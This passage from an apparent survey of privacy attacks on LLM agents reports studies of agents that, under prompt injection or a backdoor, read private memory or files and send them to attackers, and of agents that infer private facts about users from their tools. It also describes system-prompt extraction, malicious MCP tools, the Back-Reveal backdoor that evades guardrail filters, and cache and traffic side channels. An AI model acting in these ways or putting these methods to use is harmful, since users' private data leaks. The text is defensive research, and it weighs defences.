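1. A language model writes five questions about the statement, which cover details such as the day, place or activity without giving away the answers.
2. Each question also asks for the source of the answer.
3. A language model scores each reply 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. A wrong detail scores 0. A correct detail with a missing or speculative reason scores at most 0.33, and only a reason that matches the candidate statement earns a higher score.
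4. The attacker averages the scores and answers "member" if the average passes a threshold.

For a candidate statement $x$, questions $q_1, \dots, q_K$ and replies $r_1, \dots, r_K$, the result is

$$s = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} R(x, q_i, r_i)$$

where $R$ is the score for one reply. If the agent has the note about Ana's group, its replies might score 1, 1, 0.67, 1 and 0.67, for an average of 0.87. If it is guessing from related notes, they might score 0.33, 0.33, 0, 0.33 and 0, for an average of 0.20. A single yes-or-no question could get the same "yes" in both cases.

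One test case shows why the request for a source matters. The agent's memory recorded that a user checked her balance in a credit-card app and that the app sent out promotions, but not that she used the app to receive them. When the attacker asked only what she used the app for, the agent combined the two facts and said that she received promotions through it. When the attacker asked for the supporting information, the agent replied that she "likely" received them that way, which showed that it was guessing.

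The researchers tested the attack on two memory systems, Mem0 and MemGPT, with notes from three collections of conversations. The attacker saw only the agent's replies. The table gives the share of members found at a 1% false-positive rate, with two simpler methods for comparison:

| Conversations | Memory system | One general question | Five yes-or-no questions | Five recall questions with sources |
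|---|---|---|---|---|
| PerLTQA | Mem0 | 0% | 0% | 72.1% |
| PerLTQA | MemGPT | 0% | 0% | 77.0% |
| LoCoMo | Mem0 | 0% | 0% | 45.2% |
| LoCoMo | MemGPT | 0% | 0% | 56.7% |
| MSC | Mem0 | 0% | 42.7% | 83.8% |
| MSC | MemGPT | 0% | 49.6% | 91.4% |

The zeros make the simpler methods look worse than they are. Asking five yes-or-no questions gave an AUC of 0.97 on PerLTQA with Mem0, compared with 0.99 for the full attack. Tied scores probably explain the zeros. If more than 1% of non-members get the highest possible score, any threshold that identifies members will exceed the permitted false-positive rate.

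Recall questions that asked for details but not for a source also found 0% of members at that rate. Asking more questions helps up to about five, after which there is little left to ask about a short note.

Suppose Ana's employer tests 100 guesses about her, five of which match stored notes. At the rate for PerLTQA with Mem0, the attack would confirm three or four of the five and wrongly confirm about one other guess. An attacker who needed more certainty would find fewer matches, since the attack found between 5% and 34% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate.

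The experiments favour the attacker by providing the exact wording of the candidate note, which the agent wrote and an outsider would rarely see. When the researchers provided a paraphrase instead, the attack still found 36% to 80% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, so exact wording helps but is not essential.

The tested agent used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (7 billion parameters), and the conversations were about everyday life. A larger model might be better at indicating when its answer is a guess, which would help the attacker, or at refusing to discuss its notes. The high results on MSC may also be partly due to the choice of test data. The members came from one conversation and the non-members from a later one, so the non-members may have had less in common with the stored notes.

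The attack also assumes that the attacker can talk to an agent that searches Ana's memory. If each user has a separate memory, her employer would need her phone, her login or a shared account. Someone with that access could ask the agent what its memory contains, so membership inference is most useful when the agent refuses to answer.

### Comparing memory, retrieval and tools

The attacks described so far were measured in different ways, so it is hard to tell whether memory leaks more than other components. Huang and colleagues tried to compare them under one protocol, CIPL (Channel Inversion for Privacy Leakage), which follows private items from their source through selection, assembly, execution and observation. As before, $U_j$ is the set of items selected in attempt $j$ and $V_j$ is the set the attacker recovers.

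Over $n$ attempts, they calculated two rates:

$$\text{complete extraction} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[U_j \subseteq V_j] \qquad \text{any extraction} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[|V_j| > 0]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If a search selects two patients' records and the reply reveals only one, the attempt counts towards any extraction but not complete extraction.

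They tested five models with 30 attacking prompts per component and repeated each test five times. The memory tests used the adapted EHRAgent and RAP. For tools, they measured leaks through the arguments that the agent writes and through tool results that it repeats to the attacker. The ranges cover the five models:

| Component | Complete extraction | Any extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 100% | 100% |
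| Retrieval | 0–21% | 80–98% |
| Tool arguments | 26–100% | 27–100% |
| Repeated tool results | 36–100% | 37–100% |

For the tools, the researchers also ran control prompts that kept the task but removed the request to disclose data. Extraction of any data then fell to between 0% and 7%. This supports the narrow conclusion that the attacking prompts caused most of the leakage through tools.

The test conditions differed too much for the table to rank the components fairly, even though memory appears to be the most dangerous. Each memory held 200 records, while the retrieval and tool stores held five items each. In a store of five, a single item can determine the result. For three of the models, retrieval leaked something in exactly 80% of attempts and revealed four of the five documents, perhaps because one document never leaked, whatever the attacker asked.

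The complete extraction rate also depends on how many items the search selects. With one document per query, retrieval leaked everything in 80% to 98% of attempts. With four, the rate was below 6% for every model, because an extraction counted as complete only if the reply revealed all four.

The choice of prompt mattered even more. Huang and colleagues compared prompts on three models, where a plain request to output the retrieved material extracted all of it in 92% to 100% of attempts, compared with 0% to 20% for their main prompts. The low retrieval figures in the main table therefore reflect prompts that were poorly suited to extracting retrieved material.

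Each of the five models leaked 55 records from EHRAgent and 57 from RAP in every repetition. These results are suspicious because language models rarely behave so uniformly and because the original MEXTRA experiment extracted only 26 records from RAP. The figures may mainly measure which records the search found, with little influence from the models.

Another table in the same paper contradicts the 100% score that the main results give for a Qwen model. In that table, the full attack extracted nothing from EHRAgent's memory with the same model. Given this contradiction and the failure of MEXTRA's prompts on Claude Opus 4.6, it is unsafe to conclude that memory always leaks.

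The experiments provide good evidence that exact matching misses some leaks. The researchers read 200 outputs and found private information in 100 of them. The automatic check missed 12 of those because the model had paraphrased or shortened the data.

### Defences at the memory store

Separating memories by user is the most important defence because it doesn't depend on recognising an attack. As with access control on a knowledge base, the software must apply this separation before the search. The same rule must cover memory shared among agents, or a patient could reach another patient's notes through a different agent. The clinic would lose the benefit of pooled examples, but could regain some of it by sharing solutions with the patients' details removed.

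Within Ana's own memory, the clinic can limit what the agent writes. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, measured what this costs. They planted random codes in 500 conversation histories and stored the histories in three ways. They then tried to extract the codes, and separately asked questions that the agent could answer only if it remembered the user. The figures are averages over different retrieval depths:

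| What the memory stores | Codes extracted, Gemma 3 12B | Questions answered, Gemma 3 12B | Codes extracted, GPT-4o-mini | Questions answered, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full messages | 73% | 57% | 70% | 59% |
| Key personal facts | 29% | 52% | 28% | 54% |
| One sentence per conversation | 27% | 50% | 2% | 52% |

Storing key facts instead of full messages reduced extraction by about 60% and useful recall by about five percentage points. One-sentence summaries almost eliminated extraction on GPT-4o-mini but added little protection on Gemma.

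These results probably exaggerate the benefit for a clinic. A summary can easily omit a random code, but it would tend to keep a key fact such as a diagnosis. Chen and colleagues also counted a leak only if the agent repeated the code exactly, which works for a code but would miss a paraphrased diagnosis. They acknowledge that real personal facts are harder to test. The clinic would therefore need an explicit rule about what to record. For scheduling, the agent only needs to store "not Monday mornings", without the reason.

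Limiting retrieval depth is less attractive when the memory contains full messages. On Gemma, increasing the depth from one record to six raised the share of questions answered from 46% to 66%, but also raised extraction from 47% to about 90%. With summaries, depth made almost no difference to extraction, because the agent could not retrieve a code that the summary had left out.

Automatic expiry deletes notes after a fixed time. None of these experiments tested it, but the effect of memory size gives a rough idea of how well it would work. If expiry halved EHRAgent's memory from 200 records to 100, the same 30 prompts would extract 45 records instead of 55. The attacker could no longer extract expired records but would get a larger share of those that remained. Expiry is therefore most useful for notes with a natural end date, such as a preference that applied only while Ana's counselling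 group was running.

Expiry and deletion also have to apply to every copy. In a smaller test with 50 histories, Chen and colleagues deleted the original message but left the summary that the agent had made from it. With key-fact summaries, the code remained recoverable in 21% of cases on Gemma, the same as with no deletion, and in 22% on GPT-4o-mini. When they also rewrote, deleted or redacted the summary, they could no longer recover any codes. If Ana asks the clinic to forget her counselling group, its software must be able to find the summaries made from the conversation in which she mentioned it.

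Instructions and filters on the agent's output are weaker. *MRMMIA* tested an instruction not to reveal, confirm or deny stored details. On PerLTQA with Mem0, it reduced the share of members found only slightly, from 72.1% to 68.9%. A similar instruction worked better in Huang and colleagues' tool tests. On GPT-4o, it cut the rate of any extraction through repeated results from 100% to 20%, and the rate of leaks through tool arguments from 99% to 46%.

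A filter that compares replies with the stored notes has the same weakness as one that protects a knowledge base. It would miss the paraphrases that Huang and colleagues found by hand, and probably the altered phone numbers in Cui and colleagues' attack. It would also miss notes leaked through a tool call.

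## Experiments on theft of the agent's context

When the clinic's assistant answers Ana, its context holds the clinic's system prompt, her conversation, the descriptions of the loaded tools and whatever those tools returned. Some developers also put credentials there, such as the password for the booking system. An attacker can ask the agent for this text, supply a tool that receives it, or infer parts of it from response times and encrypted traffic.

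The choice of attack depends on what the attacker wants. Every patient's session starts with the same system prompt, so any patient can try asking for it. Ana's conversation is only in her own session, so another patient cannot get it by questioning the assistant, but a tool that runs in her session might receive it.

### Asking for the system prompt

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask*, had a coding agent do the asking. It has 28 techniques written by the researchers, half of them single questions and half longer conversations. It picks the technique $s$ with the highest score:

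$$\text{UCB}(s) = \bar{r}_s + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_s}}$$

Here $\bar{r}_s$ is the technique's success rate so far, $n_s$ is the number of times the agent has tried it, $N$ is the total number of attempts and $c$ is $\sqrt{2}$. The second term favours techniques that the agent has rarely used. After five attempts, a technique that worked three times out of four scores 1.65, while one that failed its only attempt scores 1.79, so the agent tries the failed technique next.

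Zheng and colleagues report extracting system prompts from all 41 commercial models they tested, 33 of them with a single question asking the model to describe its own instructions. But the attacker had no true prompt to compare the answers with, so the researchers counted an extraction as successful if different attempts produced similar text, with an average similarity of at least 0.7. As they acknowledge, this measures agreement rather than accuracy, and a model can repeat the same false account. Eleven models named the wrong developer, and six of those never gave the right one. Only 2% of the extractions were verbatim, while 68% contained little more than a basic identity and general guidelines. Some of the models may have had no hidden prompt, since developers who reach a model through a programming interface usually write the system prompt themselves.

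A smaller experiment with known prompts is more informative. Zheng and colleagues tested four models that were current in January 2026, with no protection, with a plain instruction not to reveal the prompt, and with a detailed description of the attack techniques. The scores measure how close the extracted text was in meaning to the real prompt, where 1 is identical:

| Model | No protection | Plain instruction | Description of attacks |
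|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |

The plain instruction reduced the average by only 6%, and the detailed description reduced it by 18%. The attack averaged 0.703 against five commercial assistants, including Cursor and Perplexity.

These scores do not measure what share of a prompt leaked. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows how such measures can mislead, using a prompt that told an agent to read the user's calendar and summarise upcoming meetings. A false version, which told the agent to refuse to do so, scored 96.7 out of 100 on one common measure because it reused most of the words, while a correct paraphrase scored 86.5. Zheng and colleagues use a different measure that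 compares whole texts, but it could have a similar weakness.

### Longer prompts and hidden output

Many extraction experiments used short prompts and chatbots that show everything they write, but an agent's prompt can run to thousands of words, and users may see only the agent's actions. Li and colleagues tested an older attack on 150 prompts, from simple personas of about 100 tokens to commercial prompts of more than 4,000. The attack recovered less as the prompts grew longer and more structured. It also did worse when software removed the model's reasoning and tool calls from the output.

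The ExtraHerO attack starts with a template of what an agent's prompt usually contains, such as a role, tools, steps and an answer format. It first finds out which of these parts the target's prompt has, then tries to extract each one separately, comparing the replies with the template to decide what to ask next. It stops when new replies add almost no new words, and starts again if the text keeps growing in a way that suggests the model is inventing material.

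On a GPT-4o chatbot, the prompts ExtraHerO recovered were on average 75% similar in meaning to the real ones, compared with 63% for the best earlier attack. It found only 31% of the prompts' key terms, but that was still more than any other attack found. Even a perfect score for key terms doesn't guarantee a faithful copy. In one example, the attack found every key term in a warehouse assistant's prompt but added duties that weren't in the original, including supplier reliability and regulatory compliance.

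Li and colleagues also attacked six agents that operate phones, websites or desktop computers by looking at the screen. Visible text on a web page asked for the agent's prompt, and the agent leaked it by typing it into the page. An outsider could therefore extract a prompt without an account. The attack beat earlier ones by an average of 12.2% in similarity to the real prompt and 34.3% in how well the extracted prompt reproduced the agent's behaviour.

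A stolen prompt can also help with later attacks. When Li and colleagues added extracted prompts to prompt injections against chatbots, even the least effective extraction method raised the attacks' success rate by 6.67%. At the clinic, the prompt might include the names of the tools that access patient records and rules for when the assistant may send those records.

### Keeping secrets out of the context

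Zheng and colleagues conclude that "prompt secrecy is not achievable with current technology". That is a strong claim to base on tests of a few dozen models, but the practical advice holds even if most extractions are incomplete. If an attack recovers only a password from a long prompt, its similarity score will be poor, but the attacker will still have the password.

A system prompt should therefore contain nothing that would cause serious harm if a stranger read it. This defence belongs in context assembly, because a model cannot reveal text it never received. The clinic's assistant can use the booking system without knowing its password. The model writes a call with a date and a doctor's name, and ordinary software attaches the password afterwards. Rules about who may see which records also belong in software that enforces them, because someone who reads a rule in the prompt can look for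 wording that gets around it.

However, context assembly cannot remove everything. The assistant needs Ana's request and its tools' descriptions to do its work, and a hostile tool can exploit that.

### What a tool can ask for

The model fills in a tool's arguments from its context, using the supplier's description of what each should contain. If the supplier of the calendar tool adds a required argument for the appointment's background, the model may fill it with a summary of Ana's whole conversation. The call would look normal because its contents match the tool's description.

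*MalTool* examines what the tool's code can do next. Its researchers distinguish three kinds of data theft:

- In remote exfiltration, the tool sends its arguments to the attacker's server.
- In local exfiltration, it saves them to a file on the user's device for later collection.
- In file-to-remote exfiltration, it reads files already on the device and sends those.

The first two depend on what the model writes into the call, but the third uses the permissions that a tool inherits from the agent. Agents commonly keep passwords and access keys in a file. Taking these out of the prompt protects them from an attacker who questions the model, but a tool with the agent's permissions can still read the file.

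The researchers had language models write the malicious code. A separate program ran each result in a closed test environment and checked its effect. For example, code for file-to-remote exfiltration passed only if a test server received the complete contents of a planted file. The program also rejected code whose structure was too similar to earlier examples. Commercial models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, produced working tools for every behaviour tested, at an average cost of one to three cents per tool.

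This produced 1,300 purely malicious tools, covering 13 behaviours that also included deleting files and hijacking processors. The researchers then made 5,727 "Trojan tools" by hiding malicious code in real tools. They manually ran 130 of these, and all still did their advertised job. The experiments did not measure how often people would install such a tool. They also did not measure how much private data an agent would pass to it, because the test program supplied the arguments.

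### How well scanners find malicious tools

The researchers tested six scanners. VirusTotal combines many antivirus programs, Bandit and Semgrep look for suspicious patterns in code, and the other three are designed for agent tools. The table shows the share of Trojan tools that each scanner missed. The last column shows the share of 1,147 collections of apparently harmless tools that each scanner wrongly flagged, calculated from the published results for each type of tool.

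| Scanner | Missed, remote | Missed, local | Missed, file-to-remote | Harmless collections flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 100% | 100% | 99% | 0% |
| Bandit | 17% | 24% | 13% | 63% |
| Semgrep | 63% | 63% | 60% | 17% |
| Tencent A.I.G | 47% | 73% | 49% | 38% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 14% | 10% | 20% | 0.6% |
| AntGroup MCPScan | 66% | 69% | 36% | 36% |
| Flagged by any of the six | 9% | 4% | 8% | 66% |

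*MalTool* concludes that existing detectors are unreliable, which is true across all 13 behaviours, but the Cisco scanner did much better on tools that steal data. If a tool platform hosted 10,000 collections, ten of which hid code that steals data, the Cisco scanner would at these rates find eight or nine of the ten and wrongly flag about 60 others, which a small team could check by hand. Using all six scanners would find at most one or two more and raise about 6,600 false alarms.

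The Cisco scanner, however, missed 90% of the Trojan tools that searched for credentials and 99% of the purely malicious tools that saved their arguments locally. It caught most of the argument-saving tools when the same code was inside a real tool. The researchers suggest that malicious code can stand out more when it doesn't fit the code around it. The malicious tools were not designed to evade any particular scanner, but a real attacker could test a tool against the scanner before publishing it.

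The tool gateway can use a scanner to decide which tools to load, but it should also limit what a loaded tool receives. The clinic could list the arguments it permits for the calendar tool and reject any call that contains others, which would block the extra argument about Ana's background. To stop a tool that reads files, the clinic would also have to run each tool without access to the agent's files and let it contact only the servers it needs. The researchers warn that such policies are hard to write without either leaving the agent exposed or preventing useful tools from working.

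### A tampered model with honest tools

Data can also leak when every tool is genuine, if someone has tampered with the model. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) describes an attack called Back-Reveal. The attacker trains an openly available model to behave normally until a request contains certain words, then publishes it as a specialised assistant. A clinic might download such a model because it seems good at answering medical questions.

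The trigger words are ordinary terms that the intended victims use, such as the name of a dementia drug. When they appear, the model calls the tool that reads the agent's memory. The model then encodes the retrieved data and puts it in the URL of a web request that looks like a search. The request goes to the attacker's server, which poses as a source of documentation, and the user still gets a helpful answer.

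Zhang and Pei tampered with three open models of 7 to 20 billion parameters and tested them with invented user data. They counted an attack as successful if the model read the memory and then sent a request to the attacker's server. For every model and subject, the attack succeeded on more than 94% of requests that contained the trigger words. With triggers of two or more words, at most 0.3% of ordinary requests set off the attack. Scores on a general test of conversation fell by less than 1%, so a clinic that tried out the model before using it would probably not notice the tampering.

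The attacker's server can also use its reply to draw out more information. A direct instruction to ask for the user's location often fails, because software between the search and the model may filter it out. The researchers trained another model to write factual sentences that hint at the missing detail, such as one saying that network speed varies by region. These hints got past a filter called NeMo Guardrails in 87% of cases and another called LLM Guard in 81%, compared with 40% and 27% for direct instructions.

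Zhang and Pei calculated the figures for longer conversations rather than measuring them in experiments with users. They estimate that five turns would leak about 7.8 of ten personal details if the user always cooperated, and 2.6 if there were a 50% chance at each turn that the user would continue and the trigger would remain active. Even the higher figure is uncertain, because their published formula gives only 5 to 6.5 details for a fully cooperative user.

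The filters Zhang and Pei tested examine search results, but the stolen data leaves in the search request. They therefore recommend controls on the tools, though they did not test these controls. The tool gateway could allow searches only on approved servers and reject web addresses that contain long encoded strings. They also recommend checking where a model came from and testing its tool calls as well as its answers. The orchestration layer is the right place for a rule against contacting an outside server after reading private memory.

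### Tool requests that disclose too much

The model and tools can disclose private details even when none of them is malicious. *Shadow Data in Tool Calls* (Shabista, Gupta and Raunak, 2026), a talk at the USENIX conference on privacy engineering, gives the example of someone who asks a home assistant about the weather at their doctor's office. The assistant sends the office's exact coordinates to a weather service. Even if the assistant runs entirely on the user's device, the service could learn when that person visits the doctor.

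Preliminary tests on a prototype assistant indicated that most of its tool calls disclosed personal or sensitive details in the arguments alone. The abstract gives no exact figures, and results from one prototype may not apply to other agents. The researchers also built a program that intercepts outgoing calls and makes their details less specific, but the reduction in leakage they give is a target, not a result.

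This approach suits the weather example, since a forecast for the town would be as useful as one for the building. It would not work for directions to the doctor's office, which require the address. The tool gateway therefore needs a separate rule for each tool, based on the least precise argument that still gives a useful answer. Such rules would also leave hostile suppliers less to steal.

### Timing a shared cache

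Some attackers don't need the agent to send them anything. When a model reads a prompt, the server calculates intermediate results for each token and can store them in a KV cache. If a later request begins with the same tokens, the server reuses these results and responds sooner. This saves a lot of computation for agents, whose requests often begin with the same long system prompt and tool descriptions.

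If different customers share the cache, response times can reveal what someone else has sent. The attacker guesses how another person's prompt begins, sends that text and measures the delay before the reply. A quick reply suggests that the guess matches something in the cache. The attacker can then extend the guess and repeat the test. If there are 50 plausible choices for each of the next ten words, testing whole phrases could take $50^{10}$ guesses, or nearly 100 quadrillion, but testing one word at a time takes at most $50 \times 10 = 500$. An attacker who has already extracted the clinic's system prompt would only have to guess the text after it.

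*Governing the KV Cache* (2026) describes three independent attacks of this kind, PROMPTPEEK, EarlyBird and InputSnatch, and reports that they reconstruct prompts with a 100% success rate. A busy service may be harder to attack, because other customers' requests also affect response times. *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (2026) addresses this problem for the attacker.

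The three attacks work because the server looks up stored results by the text alone. If $H$ is the function that turns tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$ into a label for the cache, everyone who sends the same text gets the same label. The remedy in *Governing the KV Cache* adds a secret $k_u$ that belongs to user $u$:

$$H(t_1, \dots, t_n) \quad \text{becomes} \quad H_{k_u}(t_1, \dots, t_n)$$

An attacker's guess then has a different label from Ana's message, even if every word is right, so it never matches her stored results. Keeping every user's cache separate would mean recomputing the shared system prompt for each user, but the paper also describes a version that preserves reuse between users.

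This protection belongs in the infrastructure layer, and the clinic has to check whom the provider counts as a user. If all the clinic's patients use one account, they may still share a cache. The provider can separate Ana from other patients only if the clinic's software identifies the patient making each request.

### Reading the shape of encrypted traffic

Someone on the same Wi-Fi network as Ana, or at her internet provider, can see her encrypted traffic but not read it. They can still work out the length of each message, because the encryption methods that protect most web traffic add a constant number of bytes to the original. Many assistants send a reply a few tokens at a time as the model writes it, so an observer sees a series of sizes and pauses that depends on the text.

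Weiss and colleagues used this in 2024 to estimate the length of each token and then had a language model guess the words. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), they reconstructed 27% of responses and identified the topic of 53%.

McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tried to identify only the topic of a conversation. They used a language model to write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and sent each version 100 times to the model under attack. They mixed these with 11,716 questions on other subjects, trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the encrypted replies, and tested the classifiers on versions of the question that were not in the training data. For 17 of the 28 models tested, the best classifier scored above 98% on a combined measure of how many target conversations it found and how many of its flags were right. Amazon's models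 were the most resistant, with scores of 71% to 78%.

The researchers also projected that, for 17 models, an observer could find 5% to 20% of the conversations about the topic with no false alarms if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned it. *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft's own account, gives the range as 5% to 50% and acknowledges that the amount of data limits these projections. A test with 11,716 ordinary questions is too small to distinguish a false-alarm rate of one in 11,716 from zero. At that rate, an observer who monitored 100,000 ordinary conversations and ten about the topic, and found one of the ten, would also get eight or nine false alarms.

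Providers responded by hiding the sizes. OpenAI and Microsoft add random text of varying length to each part of a reply, and Mistral has a similar measure. Microsoft reports that this reduced the attack on its own service to a level it no longer considers a practical risk. But McDonald and Bar Or tested random padding, sending tokens in groups and adding extra packets, and found that none gave complete protection. iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reported that there was no indication anyone had used the attack outside research.

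### What an agent's traffic reveals

An agent's traffic can be more distinctive than a chatbot's, because each search, pause and returned file affects it. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on the encrypted traffic between users and 50 agents, and it identified the correct agent 86.7% of the time. An observer who sees someone repeatedly use an agent for diagnosing disease could suspect that the person is ill without being able to read the messages.

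The researchers then tried to guess which of 12 occupational groups a person belonged to from the mix of agents they used. The top three guesses included the right group for 73.9% of simulated users in occupations with more tasks that language models could affect, and for 69.1% of 49 real participants. Three random guesses would include the right group 25% of the time. With simulated users from all occupations, accuracy fell to 58.9%.

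In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) tested whether an observer could tell which of ten kinds of task, such as clinical reasoning, contract analysis or fixing software, a group of agents was working on together. The observer saw the encrypted traffic between the agents and the language model but not the agents' messages to one another. Guessing would be right 10% of the time. The classifier was right about 85% of the time with traffic from the whole group, and 66.5% or 78% with traffic from a single agent, depending on how the agents were organised.

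Padding would not solve this problem. When the researchers removed all information about sizes, the classifier still identified 54% to 59% of tasks from the timing and order of the traffic. Its accuracy dropped to 52% when it had learned from groups organised differently. The set-up was also easier than real surveillance because all the agents used one small model on the researchers' own server, the observer knew the ten possible tasks in advance, and the traffic from each task was already separate.

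Hiding the timing means delaying messages so that they leave in batches, or sending dummy traffic while the agent is idle. Both measures belong in the infrastructure layer, and they slow messages down or use more bandwidth. Zhang and colleagues made only an initial analysis of such defences. The clinic could send each reply as a single block, which hides the lengths of individual tokens but not the wait while the assistant searches the calendar. It could also run the model on its own network, which would hide traffic to the model from an internet provider, but Ana's connection to the assistant would still cross the internet.

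## Experiments and measurements on sequences of tool calls

In tool-chain abuse, the agent leaks data through calls that are each acceptable alone. A tool gateway that checks calls one at a time allows any sequence of permitted calls, including sequences the clinic would reject. Shen and colleagues point out that only the pattern of data flow reveals such a theft.

Sequences of tool calls can leak private information in two ways. An attacker may get the agent to move data from a private store to an outside address. The agent may also, with no attacker involved, combine harmless facts from several tools and infer private information that no single tool returned.

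### Moving data with honest tools

Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, describe thefts in which every tool is genuine. The attacker plants text where an agent may read it and controls an address that can receive data. The attacker does not have to break into a server, know which files the victim keeps or contact the victim. The attack has three phases:

1. In ingestion, the agent reads the planted text while doing an ordinary task, such as searching social media posts.
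2. In collection, the model follows the hidden instructions and calls a tool that reads private data, such as files or old messages.
3. In disclosure, the model calls a tool that can reach the internet and puts the data in its arguments.

In the main example, a user asks for recent posts about a conference and receives them as usual, but the agent also emails the attacker a settings file containing access keys.

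Zhao and colleagues identify two root causes. MCP does not isolate content from tools, so text that one tool returns can influence which tool the model calls next. It also does not enforce least privilege, so an agent asked for social media posts can call a tool that reads local files if that tool is loaded, even though the task does not need it.

### A census of capabilities

The three phases require the same things as Willison's lethal trifecta: untrusted content, private data and a way to send data out. To find out how common these are, Zhao and colleagues collected 1,360 MCP servers, with 12,230 tools, from two hosting sites and a public list. A language model read the tool descriptions and marked 5,666 tools as potentially useful for at least one phase. The researchers then ran the tools in Cursor, an AI code editor, and three reviewers checked the results. They confirmed 1,062 tools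 on 370 servers, or 8.7% of all the tools collected and 27.2% of the servers.

| Confirmed capability | Tools | Servers |
|---|---|---|
| Reads outside content | 487 | 128 |
| Reads private data | 406 | 155 |
| Sends data out | 190 | 96 |
| All three | 2 | 2 |
| At least one | 1,062 | 370 |

These figures count what tools can do, whether or not their code has flaws. An email tool, for example, is in the table because it sends email. The census therefore cannot show how many users have a dangerous combination installed, how often a model would obey planted text, or whether anyone has stolen data this way.

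Only two servers have all three capabilities, so an attacker nearly always depends on the combination of servers a user has installed. Based on the published counts, someone who picked five of these servers at random would have roughly a 5% chance of getting all three capabilities, and someone who picked ten would have roughly a 22% chance. The real figure could be much higher, because people install web, file and email tools on purpose.

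The census probably also missed some capable tools, because about 30% of the servers needed accounts with outside services that the researchers could not easily open, and several others did not run reliably. The sample is also small compared with the number of servers that may exist. *Exposed by Design* (2026) cites an estimate of more than 21,000 MCP-related endpoints on the internet in May 2026, and *Unsafe by Flow* (2026) started from 63,639 code repositories, though not all of those contained working servers.

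### How often the chains worked

Zhao and colleagues also built ten chains from popular tools and tried each one ten times in Cursor. Nine chains leaked data at least once, but only 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. The most successful chain worked eight times. The one that never worked combined a web reader, a work planner and a tool for naming music collections, and the researchers suggest that the model had no natural reason to use these together.

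They then tested one chain, from a web page through a local file to an email, with three wordings of the planted text in up to five agent applications. Adding up the results for each model gives:

| Model | Successful thefts | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45 | 60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53 | 75 |
| GPT-4.1 | 12 | 75 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 11 | 75 |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 75 |

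The two models that resisted every attempt had access to the same tools as the others, so missing safeguards in MCP only partly explain the thefts. The application matters too, since nine of the 12 thefts with GPT-4.1 happened in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The two models' results are encouraging but limited, because the researchers used only three wordings and did not adapt them to each model, whereas a determined attacker would.

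The applications also ran every call without asking the user, as many people allow. Zhao and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that about 20% of new users and more than 40% of experienced users approve all actions automatically. A user who had to approve an email to an unknown address might stop the theft at the last step.

Li, He and colleagues (2025) found in *STAC* that sequences of harmless-looking tool calls reached a harmful end in 91.2% of cases on average. This figure covers more than data theft, since the attacks' goals included ten kinds of failure, such as the destruction of files.

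### Inferring what no tool returned

Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More*, study leaks that need no attacker. In their example, an employee asks an assistant to prepare a weekly expense report. The assistant consults four tools, which return a restaurant receipt, a calendar entry for a lunch, a contact card, and a record of a search about whether non-compete agreements are valid. From these, the assistant infers that the employee had a job interview with a competitor's recruiter, and it says so in the report that goes to the employee's manager.

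Qiao and colleagues call this Tools Orchestration Privacy Risk (TOP-R) and define it by three conditions. Let $I$ be the user's instruction, $o_1, \dots, o_N$ the tools' outputs, $S$ the private fact and $\delta$ the probability at which an inference counts as reliable. Then:

1. The conclusion is sensitive, meaning that $S$ belongs to a list of protected categories drawn from privacy laws and standards.
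2. No single source reveals it: $P(S \mid I, o_i) < \delta$ for every $i$.
3. The sources together reveal it: $P(S \mid I, o_1, \dots, o_N) \ge \delta$.

Some invented numbers show how the expense report can meet the last two conditions. Suppose that one business lunch in 50 is a job interview, so the odds are 1 to 49, and that $\delta$ is 90%. If the recruiter's contact card multiplies the odds by 20, the probability of an interview rises to 29%. If the legal search multiplies them by 30, it rises to 38%. Neither is close to 90%. But if the two clues are independent, together they multiply the odds by 600, and the probability becomes

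$$\frac{600}{600 + 49} \approx 92\%$$

The receipt and the calendar entry add only that the lunch took place. The example also shows a weakness of any fixed threshold. At 38%, the legal search counts as harmless by itself, but a suspicious manager might already act on it.

### The benchmark and its results

To test how often agents do this, Qiao and colleagues built TOP-Bench, a set of 300 cases. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 took turns proposing a private conclusion and then fragments that would support it, and checking that no single fragment revealed it. The researchers then turned the fragments into simulated tool outputs and added one or two irrelevant tools to each case.

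The researchers tested six models. Each model chose its tools, read the outputs and wrote a reply. A separate model judged whether the reply contained explicit leakage, meaning that it revealed the private fact. The researchers then named the private fact and asked the tested model to answer yes or no on whether the fact could be fully inferred from the evidence. They counted a "yes" as implicit leakage.

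In the March 2026 version of the paper, overall leakage, which counts every case with either kind of leakage, averaged 62.11% and ranged from 35.33% for GPT-5.2 to 79.33% for Qwen3-235B-Instruct. The reasoning version of the same Qwen model leaked less, at 60.67%, although Qiao and colleagues suggest that stronger reasoning makes leakage worse.

An agent could avoid all leaks by refusing to work, so the researchers combine safety with usefulness. If $T$ is the share of tasks completed and $L$ the overall leakage rate, the score is

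$$H = \frac{2\,T\,(1 - L)}{T + (1 - L)}$$

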